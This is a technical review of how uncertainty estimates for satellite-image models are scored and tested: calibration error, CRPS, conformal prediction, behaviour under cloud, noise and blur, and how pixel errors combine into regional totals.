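Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, can be lower for a model that misreports its probabilities than for an honest one. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which events have different true probabilities, spread evenly between one third and two thirds. An honest model predicts each event's exact probability, so no two predictions are equal. If testers group only identical predictions, each group contains one event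 that either happened or did not, and every gap between prediction and outcome is at least one third. A model that always predicts 50% puts all the events in one group, and its measured error shrinks towards zero as events accumulate.

*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that wider bins reduce this unfairness but don't remove it. Suppose 1,000 events have true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the predictions are grouped into ten equal bins. The honest model has an expected ECE of about 0.03 by chance alone, because each bin has only 100 events. The constant 50% prediction has an expected ECE of about 0.01.

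A developer who picks the model with the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) will tend to favour models with vague forecasts, even without intending to cheat. The choice can also depend on the number of bins, which is arbitrary. When Lu and colleagues compared versions of an image classifier, the relationship between accuracy and measured calibration error reversed between 5 bins and 2,000 bins. Wide bins can also hide errors. If events given a 62% probability occur 78% of the time, and an equal number given 78% occur 62% of the time, a bin from 60% to 80% shows no gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency.

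Both groups propose a repair in which testers add up p − y within each bin, square each bin's total, sum the squares over all bins and divide by n². The expected score is then a term for true bias plus a term that does not depend on the predictions, so honest probabilities score best. The repair works when testers score a whole batch at once. For forecasts issued one after another, *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that no measure can be exactly truthful and also reliably separate calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones.

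A proper score alone does not show whether a model is calibrated. Hartline and colleagues note that even a perfectly calibrated model has a Brier score above zero when the events are uncertain. Testers therefore need a proper score to rank models and a calibration check to find what is wrong with them.

### Scores for ranges and ensembles

Heights and temperatures need a score for a whole predicted distribution. The usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

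CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx

F(x) is the predicted probability that the true value is at most x, and the bracket is 1 if the true value y is at most x and 0 otherwise. This amounts to calculating a Brier score for every possible threshold and adding them up. CRPS is proper, and has the same units as the quantity itself. For an ensemble of M members it becomes

CRPS = (1/M) Σ |xₘ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σ Σ |xₘ − xₖ|

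The first term of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the average absolute error of the ensemble members. The second term measures their spread and is subtracted from the first. Lower scores are better. With three predictions of 18, 20 and 25 m and a true height of 21 m, the CRPS is 2.67 − 1.56 = 1.11 m. For a single prediction, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

Small ensembles score worse than they should because the double sum includes the zero difference between each member and itself. The "fair" CRPS corrects this by dividing the double sum by 2M(M − 1) instead. In the three-member example, this lowers the score substantially, to 0.33 m.

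The interval score for a range is the range's width plus a penalty of 2/α times the distance by which the truth falls outside it. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so missing by 1 m adds as much to the score as widening the range by 20 m.

Forecasters also compare the spread of an ensemble with the error of its mean:

ratio = √((M + 1)/M) × √(average s²) / √(average (x̄ − y)²)

Here s² is the variance among the members, calculated with M − 1 in the denominator, and x̄ is their mean. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means overconfidence. The first factor corrects for the ensemble's finite size. If the truth behaves like one more member, with variance σ², its squared distance from the ensemble mean averages σ² + σ²/M, because the mean of a few members is uncertain. Without the correction, a perfect ensemble of 10 members would look about 5% underdispersed, and one of 50 members would look 1%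 underdispersed.

The ratio is an average, so it can equal 1 when the spread is too wide on calm days and too narrow in storms. Grouping the forecasts by their spread reveals this.

### Letting the model abstain

In selective prediction, the model abstains on the cases it is least confident about, much as Kondylatos and colleagues discarded their least confident cases. The risk–coverage curve plots the error rate on the remaining cases against coverage at many cut-offs, which tests discrimination directly. "Coverage" here means the share of cases the model answers, not the coverage of a range.

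Suppose a model mislabels 200 of the 1,000 pixels in a land-cover map, and is then allowed to abstain on the 200 pixels where it is least confident. If its confidence is uninformative, about 160 errors remain among the other 800 pixels, and the error rate is still about 20%. If 80 errors remain, the rate halves to 10%. If the model abstains on exactly the pixels it mislabeled, no errors remain. When the error rate is plotted against the share of pixels the model abstains on, a useful confidence measure gives a steadily falling curve, and a flat curve means abstaining does not help.

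Better calibration does not necessarily improve the curve. Temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfidence, divides all the raw class scores by one constant. On a two-class map, this moves every confidence towards 50% but keeps the pixels in the same order of confidence, so ECE can fall while the curve stays the same.

Allowing a model to abstain also cannot prevent errors it makes with full confidence. When Lehmann and colleagues simulated the heaviest cloud over satellite images, the models still gave a prediction in nearly every case, although their average accuracy was only 15%.

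### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the width of a model's ranges from its errors on labels held back from training. It works with any model and makes no assumption about the shape of the errors. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has five steps:

1. Divide the labelled data at random into a fitting set and a calibration set of m cases.
2. Train the model on the fitting set only.
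3. Calculate the absolute error for each calibration case and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. For an accepted miss rate α, calculate k = (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up, and take the k-th smallest error as the threshold q.
5. For each new case, give the range from the prediction minus q to the prediction plus q.

For example, 19 calibration stands might have errors of 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 3.0, 3.3, 3.7, 4.2, 4.8, 5.5, 6.4 and 9.0 m. For 90% coverage, k = 0.9 × 20 = 18, so q is the 18th smallest error, 6.4 m. A new stand with a predicted height of 22 m gets a range of 15.6 to 28.4 m.

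The rule works because the error on the new stand is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, and in 18 of them it is no larger than the 18th calibration error. If k is greater than m, the range is infinite, so a finite 90% range needs at least 9 calibration cases and a finite 99% range at least 99.

*Conformal Prediction for Spatially Dependent Data via Sequential Whitening* (Sen and Saha, 2026) states the guarantee as two limits on coverage, which is at least 1 − α and, if no two errors are equal, at most 1 − α + 1/(m + 1). These limits apply to coverage averaged over many possible calibration sets. With 19 independent stands, a particular user's coverage falls between about 77% and 98% nine times in ten. With 999 stands, that range narrows to between about 88% and 91.5%.

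In this version every pixel gets a range of the same width. Conformalized quantile regression avoids this by starting from a model that predicts a lower and an upper quantile. Each calibration case is scored by how far the true value lies outside that range, and the score is negative if the value lies inside. The method then moves both ends of every range outward by the threshold, or inward if the threshold is negative. All the ranges change by the same amount, so difficult pixels keep their wider ranges.

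In classification, the score is one minus the probability the model assigned to the true class, and the output is a set of classes. With a threshold of 0.7, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.3. A pixel with probabilities of 0.50 for forest, 0.35 for shrub and 0.15 for crops gets the set {forest, shrub}.

### Conformal prediction on satellite maps

Singh, Moncrieff and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification for probabilistic machine learning in earth observation using conformal prediction*, reviewed the catalogues of Google Earth Engine, a platform for satellite data. Of 87 datasets made with machine learning, 17 came with some estimate of uncertainty, and the makers of only one had even partly checked its estimate. Singh and colleagues then applied conformal prediction to three maps.

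A study of canopy height in Africa assigned whole countries at random to training, calibration or testing. Its 95% ranges covered 95.15% of more than 31 million test points and averaged 9.28 m in width. As in Young and Keshav's biomass study, the reference values were GEDI's own readings, which contain errors. The ranges were unusually wide over salt pans and desert, where the model had trouble with bright ground.

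A map of invasive trees in South Africa used fewer than 1,500 labelled points. It gave each location a set of possible classes, intended to include the right class 90% of the time. The sets included it 92% of the time and had 1.53 classes on average. A land manager could inspect the places where pine was one of several candidates and send crews straight to those where it was the only one.

The third case was Dynamic World, Google's global land-cover map. Singh and colleagues calibrated it on 80% of 409 labelled images, without needing access to the model. The calibration images contain more than 80 million pixels, but pixels in the same image tend to share errors, so they provide much less information than the same number of independent pixels would.

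Carbon markets show why coverage matters. Singh and colleagues explain that some protocols award credits for the lower end of the estimated range of stored carbon instead of the best estimate. If the range is too narrow, the project receives credits for carbon it may not have stored.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The conformal guarantee applies to average coverage over all cases, not to coverage in each region. Suppose 10% of a map is mangrove, and a model's 90% ranges contain 60% of the true values there and 93.3% everywhere else. Overall coverage is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 93.3% ≈ 90%, so the guarantee holds even though the mangrove ranges miss the true value 40% of the time, four times the intended 10%.

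A modest difference in difficulty can cause this. If the errors are bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of 3 m in most of the map and 6.5 m in the mangroves, a single threshold of 5.5 m produces almost exactly those figures. The rare group may also be the important one. In a test on images of skin lesions, *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that coverage was too high for ordinary moles and too low for melanoma, although the overall target was met.

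The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint probability. Nearby forest stands have related errors, but Sen and Saha explain that dependent errors can still be exchangeable if the calibration sites and the new sites come from the same random sample. The guarantee may not hold when they do not, for instance when crews measure the forests they can reach and the map covers the rest.

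Sen and Saha tested this with air-pollution data from 723 monitors in the United States. They held out one state at a time and predicted its readings from the other states, using their own adjusted version of conformal prediction. Average coverage was 88% for 90% ranges, but it varied widely by region. It was 74% in the six regions where the model's errors were largest relative to its ranges, and 98% in the seven where they were smallest. Sen and Saha could predict these failures fairly well, but only by using readings from half the monitors in each region, so a mapmaker with no labels in a region cannot run that check.

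Spatial dependence does not always noticeably affect coverage. *Reducing the Uncertainty in Determining the Origin of Natural Commodities*, a 2026 paper that estimates where trees of different kinds grew, found that coverage stayed stable as the distance to the nearest training sample increased.

### Local and weighted versions

One remedy is to calculate a separate threshold for each biome, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. The guarantee then applies within every biome, if its calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable. *pintervals* (2026) notes that every group needs enough labelled calibration points of its own. A biome with only eight labelled plots gets an infinite 90% range.

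Local versions instead give more weight to calibration points near the new site. In a simulation by Sen and Saha with all calibration sites far from the targets, a local method gave infinite ranges at 25% of the targets, and its finite ranges covered 87.6% instead of 90%. Weaker localization avoids infinite ranges but brings back the original problem, and the right balance is unknown in practice.

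Another approach weights the calibration errors to match the mix of inputs in the new region. If steep slopes are twice as common there as in the calibration data, each calibration error from a steep slope counts double. The mapmaker has to estimate these weights. They cannot correct for terrain that is missing from the calibration data, or for cases where the same image corresponds to a different height in the new region.

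*Self-Organized Conformal Prediction* (2026) explains that, without assumptions about the data, a method can guarantee coverage for every possible input only if its ranges are so wide that they are essentially uninformative. Even the ordinary guarantee can require much larger areas. In the study of tree origins, areas with a stated probability of 95% contained the true origin for 82–91% of samples, and for only 60% of pines. Conformal areas contained it for 96–98% but were 2.6 to 8.3 times as large, and for birch they covered almost the whole study area. Much of the extra size came from the higher coverage, and at equal coverage the conformal areas were smaller.

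### Testing without a known uncertainty

Testing a stated standard deviation, such as 3 m for a pixel's height, requires many pixels, because each pixel has one true height and so gives only one error. Testers can divide each error by its stated standard deviation and look at the results together. These values should average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. If their standard deviation is 2, the errors are typically twice as large as the stated standard deviations imply.

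Sialelli and colleagues distinguish three situations for a global map. Where labels are plentiful, mapmakers can verify calibration directly for each biome. Where a region has no labels, they can leave another entire biome out of training and test the model on that biome. Elsewhere, the map's documentation should say that nobody has verified the uncertainty. A weaker check is whether the uncertainty rises as pixels become less like the training data, which shows that it responds to unfamiliar inputs but not that its size is right.

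A simulation can supply the missing reference. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *How Certain are Uncertainty Estimates?*, built three datasets with this aim. The first concerns the biomass of single trees and treats a standard forestry equation as the exact truth:

B = 0.0673 × (ρD²H)^0.976

B is the biomass in kilograms, ρ the density of the wood, D the trunk diameter in centimetres and H the height in metres. Wang and colleagues drew realistic diameters and heights, calculated the true biomass and then added noise to the measurements that a network would receive. A recorded height of 20 m could then come from a tree of 19 m or 21 m. They simulated 400 million trees for each noise level and took the spread of true biomass among trees with similar noisy measurements as the reference uncertainty.

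The test covered two networks that predict a variance, one of which also receives the noise level of its inputs. The table shows typical errors as percentages.

| Noise in the measurements | Error in biomass, two networks | Error in stated uncertainty, two networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6%, 8% | 999%, 931% |
| 5% | 8%, 11% | 134%, 142% |
| 10% | 14%, 15% | 23%, 20% |
| 15% | 24%, 19% | 63%, 48% |
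| 20% | 29%, 31% | 96%, 88% |

The networks were most accurate in the case where their uncertainty was furthest off, which is strong evidence that checking accuracy is no substitute for testing uncertainty. At 1% noise, the networks' own errors were probably much larger than the tiny spread they were supposed to estimate. The stated uncertainty was the wrong size, but it did rise and fall with the true noise, with correlations above 0.94 for 90% of test points. Sixteen times as much training data reduced the error at 10% noise only slightly, from 23% to 21% for one network and from 20% to 19% for the other.

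The second dataset contains about 6 million images of Berlin, rendered from three-dimensional models of the city. Each of 10,000 scenes appears with two kinds of sensor noise and with changes in camera angle, each at four strengths, with 50 random versions at each strength. Wang and colleagues trained a network on clean images to outline buildings, then used the variation in its output across the 50 versions as the reference uncertainty. Both methods they tested gave higher uncertainty than this reference in every condition. The reference is less reliable than the one for trees because it comes from another network instead of a known equation.

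For the third dataset, remote-sensing experts cast ten votes on the land type of each labelled area in ten European cities. Training a network on the distribution of votes instead of the majority vote reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) from 9.8% to 5.8%, with little effect on accuracy. The votes measure how much experts disagree, which is useful where classes are ambiguous, but all ten votes can be for the wrong land type.

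## What tests of satellite-image models have found

Most tests of satellite-image models use new images from the same places and sensors as the training images. In these tests, several kinds of uncertainty estimate help to find errors. Fewer studies have used degraded images or new conditions, and most of the same estimates fail in those studies.

### Errors on familiar data

Rey, Mnih and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty evaluation of segmentation models for Earth observation*, tested whether uncertainty identifies a model's mistakes in segmentation, which assigns every pixel a class. They used two sets of Sentinel-2 images. PASTIS has 2,433 year-long image series of French farmland, with reliable labels for 18 crops. ForTy has about 200,000 samples of forest and other land cover from around the world, with labels of uneven quality from more than 20 sources. On PASTIS they trained three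 network designs, each as a single network, as an ensemble of five and as a stochastic segmentation network. On ForTy they used only a transformer, a design that directly relates distant parts of the input.

The ensembles made the best maps. Rey and colleagues scored each map by dividing the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class by their combined area, then averaging over the classes. On PASTIS the transformer scored 64.8% as a single network and 66.2% as an ensemble, and on ForTy it scored 66.0% and up to 68.5%. But the ensembles were no better than a single network at identifying which pixels were wrong. A low probability for the top class, the simplest signal, identified errors best, while disagreement among the five networks identified them poorly. This is probably because many errors on familiar data come from crops that look alike, which makes all the networks uncertain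 in the same way. The network design mattered more than the uncertainty method, and on PASTIS the transformer clearly beat the two convolutional designs.

No method was good at finding individual wrong pixels. But the uncertainty averaged over a whole image correlated closely with the quality of the map, so a mapmaker could use it to choose which images to check by hand.

Yadav and colleagues compared Gaussian and quantile ranges for estimates of height and biomass. They used a year of monthly radar and optical images to estimate building heights in Estonia, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland, and canopy height and biomass in Finland. The table gives the root mean square error (RMSE) and the coverage on test patches.

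| Quantity | RMSE, Gaussian | Errors within 1σ (ideal 68%) | Errors within 2σ (ideal 95%) | RMSE, quantile | Values in the 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building height | 2.56 m | 68% | 94% | 2.37 m | 82% |
| Canopy height | 2.33 m | 82% | 94% | 2.54 m | 79% |
| Biomass | 30.1 tons | 75% | 96% | 32.7 tons | 82% |

The figures in the last column are inflated because Yadav and colleagues counted a true value as covered if it lay within 1 m of the range, or within 10 tons for biomass. The 1 m allowance is generous when the typical canopy error is about 2 m. If the errors were normally distributed and of that size everywhere, a range that covered 79% of heights with the allowance would cover only about 55% without it. The Gaussian figures have no such allowance and are more convincing, although the canopy ranges are too wide for ordinary errors.

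For canopies above about 37 m and biomass above about 500 tons, both models gave wider ranges but still missed many true values. Yadav and colleagues grouped the results by true value, which exaggerates this failure for the same reason that Schrödter and colleagues found in their own tree-height data. Less than 1% of the data lies above these thresholds, so the failure hardly affects the average coverage.

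Yadav and colleagues left tests under distribution shift to later work, but they did apply an existing global canopy-height model, an ensemble of five networks with Gaussian outputs, to the Finnish test patches. Its RMSE was 5.54 m, more than twice that of their own Gaussian model, yet 79% of its errors fell within one predicted standard deviation and 94% within two. A model can evidently lose a lot of accuracy on a new dataset and still give uncertainty ranges of about the right size.

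### Sixteen encoders under cloud, noise and blur

Confidence held up much less well when Lehmann and colleagues degraded the images step by step. They used 16 frozen encoders. Eight were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven were pretrained on ordinary photographs, such as those in ImageNet, and one was a baseline that applies random filters without any pretraining.

Lehmann and colleagues trained a linear head on each encoder for four classification datasets, in which every image has one label. For five segmentation datasets, which cover clouds, land cover, farm fields and buildings, they trained a small decoder on 15 of the encoders, leaving out the random filters. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five severities. The cloud covered about 20% of the image at severity 1 and all of it at severity 5. They left artificial cloud out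 of the segmentation tests because one of those datasets includes real cloud as a class to be mapped.

On clean images, the satellite and photograph encoders performed almost equally well, with average accuracies of 0.847 and 0.839 and expected calibration errors (ECE) of 0.034 and 0.038. The random filters were much less accurate, at 0.739, but almost as well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.039. On degraded images, the three were no longer similarly calibrated.

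| Test images | Accuracy, all 16 encoders | ECE, satellite encoders | ECE, photograph encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Noise, severity 3 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Noise, severity 5 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Blur, severity 3 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Blur, severity 5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

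Almost all of this calibration error was overconfidence. Under cloud, the models' average confidence, roughly estimated by adding average ECE to average accuracy, was about two-thirds at both severity 3 and severity 5, although accuracy more than halved between them. Low accuracy is expected because nobody could reliably classify an image that is entirely cloud, but the models' confidence should have fallen too.

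The satellite encoders had the higher expected calibration error (ECE) in all 15 combinations of defect and severity, and they were no more accurate under these defects. The extra spectral bands that some encoders received on two of the datasets do not explain the gap in calibration. On the two datasets where every encoder received the same three colour bands, the gap under severity 3 cloud was slightly larger, at 0.44 against 0.25.

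An encoder's results on clean images did not predict whether it would stay calibrated under cloud. Swin-Tiny, which was trained on photographs, had the highest expected calibration error (ECE) of the 16 encoders on clean images, at 0.064, but the lowest under severity 3 cloud, at 0.09. The ECE of Clay, which was trained on satellite images, rose from 0.025 on clean images to 0.73 under the heaviest cloud.

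Lehmann and colleagues measured such changes of order with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Between clean images and images with severity 3 cloud, τ was 0.39 for accuracy but only 0.07 for ECE. About 64 of the 120 pairs of encoders kept their order in calibration, hardly more than the 60 expected by chance. With so few encoders, any single τ is imprecise, but the calibration ranking was largely lost under all three defects. Under noise, the accuracy ranking was largely lost too, with a τ of 0.05 at severity 3.

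In the segmentation tests, too, the calibration ranking under noise was almost unrelated to the ranking on clean images by severity 2. Cutting the training data had a similar effect, even with the images unchanged. When Lehmann and colleagues trained the classification heads on 1% of the data instead of 75%, the accuracy ranking mostly held (τ = 0.75), but the calibration ranking changed much more (τ = 0.28).

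### Attempts to repair the confidence

Lehmann and colleagues tried three remedies on the classification datasets. Temperature scaling barely changed calibration under cloud. At severity 3, the ECE went from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the photograph encoders. They had fitted the scaling constant on 400 clean images, as a developer without labelled cloudy images would have to, so it corrected only the small miscalibration on clean data.

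An ensemble of five heads improved calibration for some encoders. Under severity 3 cloud, it lowered the ECE of OLMo-Base, a satellite encoder, from 0.44 to about 0.35, but most encoders improved far less. For Prithvi, another encoder, the ensemble improved calibration slightly under light cloud and worsened it under the heaviest cloud. All five heads used the same frozen encoder, so their predictions could not differ based on details that the encoder had lost. Five fully separate networks might do better, but the experiment did not include them.

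A Gaussian-process head was the only remedy with a large effect. It roughly halved ECE under severe cloud at similar accuracy, but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108, which makes it a poor choice for users whose images are mostly clear. It was also hard to fit, and the first version gave unstable results for several encoders.

On clean images, abstaining on the 10% of cases with the lowest confidence raised accuracy on the rest, but the gain shrank towards zero as the images got worse. Under heavy noise, abstaining slightly lowered accuracy for three satellite encoders, because the discarded predictions were right more often than the ones kept. Lehmann and colleagues also measured the area between each model's risk–coverage curve and the best possible curve. It grew from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 under severity 3 cloud, so confidence had become a much worse guide to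 which predictions were wrong.

### Embeddings that barely move

Lehmann and colleagues looked for an explanation in the embedding, the list of numbers that an encoder produces for each image. They compared the embeddings of clean and degraded versions of the same images on a similarity scale where 1 means the images keep the same arrangement relative to one another. Similarity averaged about 0.82 for the satellite encoders and 0.61 for the photograph encoders.

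The linear head calculates its confidence from the embedding alone, so its confidence stays high if the embedding of a cloudy image stays close to that of the clear one. Accuracy still fell as much as with the other encoders, so the small movements in the embedding must have removed the details needed to tell the classes apart. With the satellite encoders, about 14% of test images had both an unusually large movement in the embedding and a confident wrong answer, compared with 6% with the photograph encoders.

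This evidence is correlational. Encoders with steadier embeddings tended to have larger increases in ECE in all 15 combinations of defect and severity, but the correlations were usually moderate (median 0.39), and only six were statistically significant. Panopticon, a satellite encoder built to accept any sensor, is a clear exception. Its embeddings were nearly as steady as the satellite average, yet it had the fewest confident errors of this kind.

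The encoders also differ in size, architecture and training method. Developers who pretrain on photographs often blur the images and change their colours, which may prepare an encoder for degraded inputs. The gap also appeared under noise and blur, so a lack of cloudy images in satellite pretraining cannot fully explain it. To isolate the cause, researchers would have to train encoders that differ only in their pretraining images. It is also unknown whether the overconfidence would persist if developers retrained the whole encoder for each task instead of freezing it.

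### Are artificial defects a fair test?

Real shifts in data can look very different from artificial cloud and noise. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that methods that made photograph classifiers more robust to synthetic defects gave little or no consistent benefit on real shifts. A model that passes a synthetic test may therefore still fail in use. It is also possible for a model to fail the test but work in use, because the test may include defects too severe to occur in a real satellite product.

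The measured losses depend heavily on how severe the simulated defects are. *REOBench* (2025), which tested satellite foundation models on six tasks with twelve kinds of image change, also found noticeable losses, but it covered only high-resolution optical images. In *RSPDBench*, Faruk, Reza and colleagues (2026) based each defect on the published specifications of the Sentinel-2 and Landsat 8 satellites. They tested seven foundation models and two networks trained from scratch on five datasets. Noise at about the level the specifications allow lowered scores by 0.8% on average, and noise five times as strong lowered them by 10.3%. The noise that cut accuracy to 15% in the experiment by Lehmann and colleagues was probably far stronger than a working satellite would produce.

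That argument is weaker for cloud, which is a normal part of optical images. The ECE of the satellite encoders rose from 0.03 to 0.12 even at severity 1, where cloud covers about a fifth of the image.

Specification-based tests also support the finding that model rankings are unstable. Faruk and colleagues compared how much scores fell when images had coarser resolution and when a calibration error made every band too bright or too dark. On one land-cover dataset, severe resolution loss lowered the score of an encoder called DINOv3-Sat by 81% and that of another, RAMEN, by 16%. A 15% brightness error lowered DINOv3-Sat's score by 0.5% and RAMEN's by 17.5%. On four of the five datasets, the foundation models' ranking under one defect was nearly the reverse of their ranking under the other.

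Training the head on degraded images recovered much of the accuracy when the developer knew which defects to expect. On one dataset, it cut the average drop in score under severe noise from 15.6% to 3.7%. Under severe resolution loss, the drop fell from 52.1% to 19.7%, and probably remained that large because the encoder's output no longer held the detail. Faruk and colleagues measured accuracy but not calibration.

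For evidence on real shifts, Lehmann and colleagues cite EarthShift, a 2026 benchmark by Kelsey Doerksen and Hannah Kerner that holds out whole regions, sensors and periods. The eight foundation models tested lost roughly 15 to 20% of their performance on the held-out data, and pretraining on satellite images did not make models more robust. The accuracy results therefore agree across artificial and real shifts. EarthShift did not measure calibration, so it is still unknown how overconfident models are under real shifts.

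### Uncertainty learned from the embedding

When class probabilities stay high on a degraded image, the embedding may still contain signs that the prediction is unreliable. In *On the Generalization of Representation Uncertainty in Earth Observation*, Kondylatos, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a small extra network to detect these signs. They first trained an image classifier and froze it, then used pairs of images to train the extra network to assign higher uncertainty to the image with the larger classification loss. Once trained, the extra network needs no labels from a new task.

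They trained versions on European Sentinel-2 images with 10 m pixels (BigEarthNet), French aerial images with 20 cm pixels (Flair) and ImageNet photographs, then applied them to other datasets, including trees in Chile and New Zealand and floating debris at sea. To score a version, they found each image's nearest neighbour in the embedding and checked whether the two had the same labels. A good uncertainty estimate should be high where the labels differ. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the BigEarthNet versions scored only 0.61 to 0.66 on colour images from BigEarthNet when the neighbour had to share every label.

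The versions trained on satellite or aerial images generally gave uncertainty estimates that were better than chance in the new regions and at sea. The versions trained on photographs mostly did worse than chance, even though their embeddings grouped similar scenes about as well. The estimates also worked best when the pixel size was close to that used in training, so a network trained on 10 m pixels may be a poor choice for drone images.

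Kondylatos and colleagues also tested real defects, using images that the makers of BigEarthNet had set aside because of heavy cloud, cloud shadow or snow. The versions trained on French aerial images gave these higher uncertainty than the clean test images at all four network sizes, while the versions trained on photographs did not. These results do not conflict with those of Lehmann and colleagues, who tested different encoders. Together, they suggest that an embedding can reveal a degraded image even when the class probabilities do not. However, the output is only a ranking, and converting it to a probability of error would require labelled data.

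In five of the six datasets, discarding the most uncertain images generally lowered the average loss of a separate model trained for the task. In the sixth, Flair, the uncertainty followed the loss on the worst pixel in each image instead of the average loss. A single uncertainty value per image can therefore overstate the difficulty of an image that is hard only in one small area.

In *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (2024), Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues use a network's internal activations to detect when new images differ from its training data. Their method sorts unlabelled images into probably familiar and probably unfamiliar groups, then trains a classifier to tell the groups apart. In 13 of 17 set-ups, the sorting was nearly as good as possible. But a model can still label an unfamiliar image correctly, so the method shows where a model needs checking more than where it is wrong.

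### Combining several warnings

*SHRUG-FM* (Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues, 2025) combines three signals that a map of burn scars, floods or landslides may be unreliable. The first compares the scene's terrain, land cover and location with those in the pretraining data. The second measures how far the scene's embedding lies from 64 typical points in the pretraining data. The third uses an ensemble, and includes both the average uncertainty of its members and how much they disagree. A small decision tree, trained on labelled examples, uses these signals to accept or reject each map.

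They counted a map as a failure if its F1 score was below 0.6, or below 0.5 for landslides, which are harder to map. The table shows how many maps failed among all test images and among the half that each method rated most reliable.

| Task | Test images | Failures overall | Failures in the trusted half, ensemble disagreement only | Failures in the trusted half, combined warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
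| Burn scars | 263 | 33% | 13.7% | 9.0% |
| Floods | 1,936 | 21% | 10.8% | 10.7% |
| Landslides | 68 | 53% | 41.2% | 42.5% |

Combining the signals clearly helped only for burn scars, and most of the benefit came from the ensemble. When Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues gave the decision tree only the two ensemble signals, the area under its risk–coverage curve (lower is better) was 0.138 for burn scars and 0.104 for floods. The full set of signals did worse, at 0.160 and 0.114. For landslides the full set did slightly better, at 0.392 against 0.412, but with 68 test images this difference means little. A tree that used only terrain, land cover and location did about as well as guessing. The team kept these features because they help a person understand why the tree rejected a map.

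Disagreement worked better here than it did for Rey and colleagues, who looked for wrong pixels in maps of crops and forests. Finding a failed map is easier than finding the wrong pixels in it.

### Which warnings survive a shift

On images similar to those used in training, a low top-class probability is a reasonable way to identify poor maps, and ensembles justify their extra computation mainly because they also improve the maps. Gaussian uncertainty ranges for tree height are roughly right on average, but not for the tallest trees.

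When the data shift, the confidence of a head on a frozen encoder is not a reliable warning of errors, with or without temperature scaling. Separately trained networks have done somewhat better. When Rey and colleagues added noise to parts of their images, uncertainty showed where it was, provided the noise was much stronger than any in training. Entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many classes, was the most useful measure for finding noise, though it had been less useful than top-class probability for finding misclassified pixels. Ensembles were best at finding noise on PASTIS, but did worse than both stochastic segmentation networks and single networks on ForTy.

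The evidence from real cloud and snow favours uncertainty estimates learned from the embedding, but only for flagging bad images. None of the studies covered here compared all of these methods on the same real shift. Until one does, mapmakers who move to a new region or sensor will need new labels from it to check whether any of the warnings work there.

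## From pixel uncertainty to the uncertainty of a map

Most users of a map need a single figure for a whole region, such as the carbon in a country's forests or the number of hectares burned last summer. *Wall-to-wall maps of canopy height and aboveground carbon across the Atlantic Forest* puts the remaining forest at 28.3 million hectares and its carbon at 1,944 million tonnes. The error in such a total depends on how the errors of individual pixels combine, which cannot be worked out from pixel ranges alone, even if their coverage is perfect. Conformal prediction does not provide this information either, because its guarantee applies to one case at a time.

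### Why averaging removes so little error

Averaging shrinks independent errors, such as the detector noise in sea surface temperatures. But neighbouring pixels on a map are affected by the same haze, gaps in the training data and model faults, so their errors are correlated.

Suppose the errors of N pixels each have an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their sum then consists of N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the regional mean, and the square root of that is its standard error:

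SE = σ × √((1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N)

The table applies this to 10,000 pixels with a σ of 60 tonnes of biomass per hectare. With 10 m pixels, the region covers 100 hectares.

| Correlation between errors | Standard error of the mean (tonnes per hectare) | Equivalent number of independent pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 6.0 | 99 |
| 0.05 | 13.4 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 26.8 | 5 |

A correlation of 0.05 would be hard to see on a scatter plot, but it makes the standard error 22 times as large. A mapmaker who ignored it would publish a 95% range of ±1.2 tonnes per hectare instead of ±26. Adding pixels with the same correlation would barely reduce the standard error, which cannot fall below σ√ρ, also about 13.4 tonnes per hectare here.

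In real maps the correlation weakens with distance, so ρ in the formula becomes the average correlation over all pairs of pixels. In a large country that average is low, so the standard error shrinks, but much less than it would with independent errors. Suppose all the pixels in a square kilometre share one error, and different square kilometres have independent errors. A country of 100,000 km² then has a billion pixels but only 100,000 independent errors. Its standard error is 0.19 tonnes per hectare, 100 times what it would be if every pixel's error were independent.

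In their 2026 guide to making large-scale maps, Sialelli and colleagues describe block kriging as the rigorous way to account for correlation between errors at different sites. The analyst fits a curve, called a variogram, to show how the difference between the errors at two sites grows with distance, then uses it to calculate the variance of the regional mean. Most mapping projects have too few validation sites to fit the variogram well, and it probably differs between regions. Sialelli and colleagues therefore ask mapmakers to measure the correlation in at least a few ecologically distinct regions. They also cite Wadoux and Heuvelink, who found that several prominent studies had ignored the correlation and published uncertainty ranges that were much too narrow.

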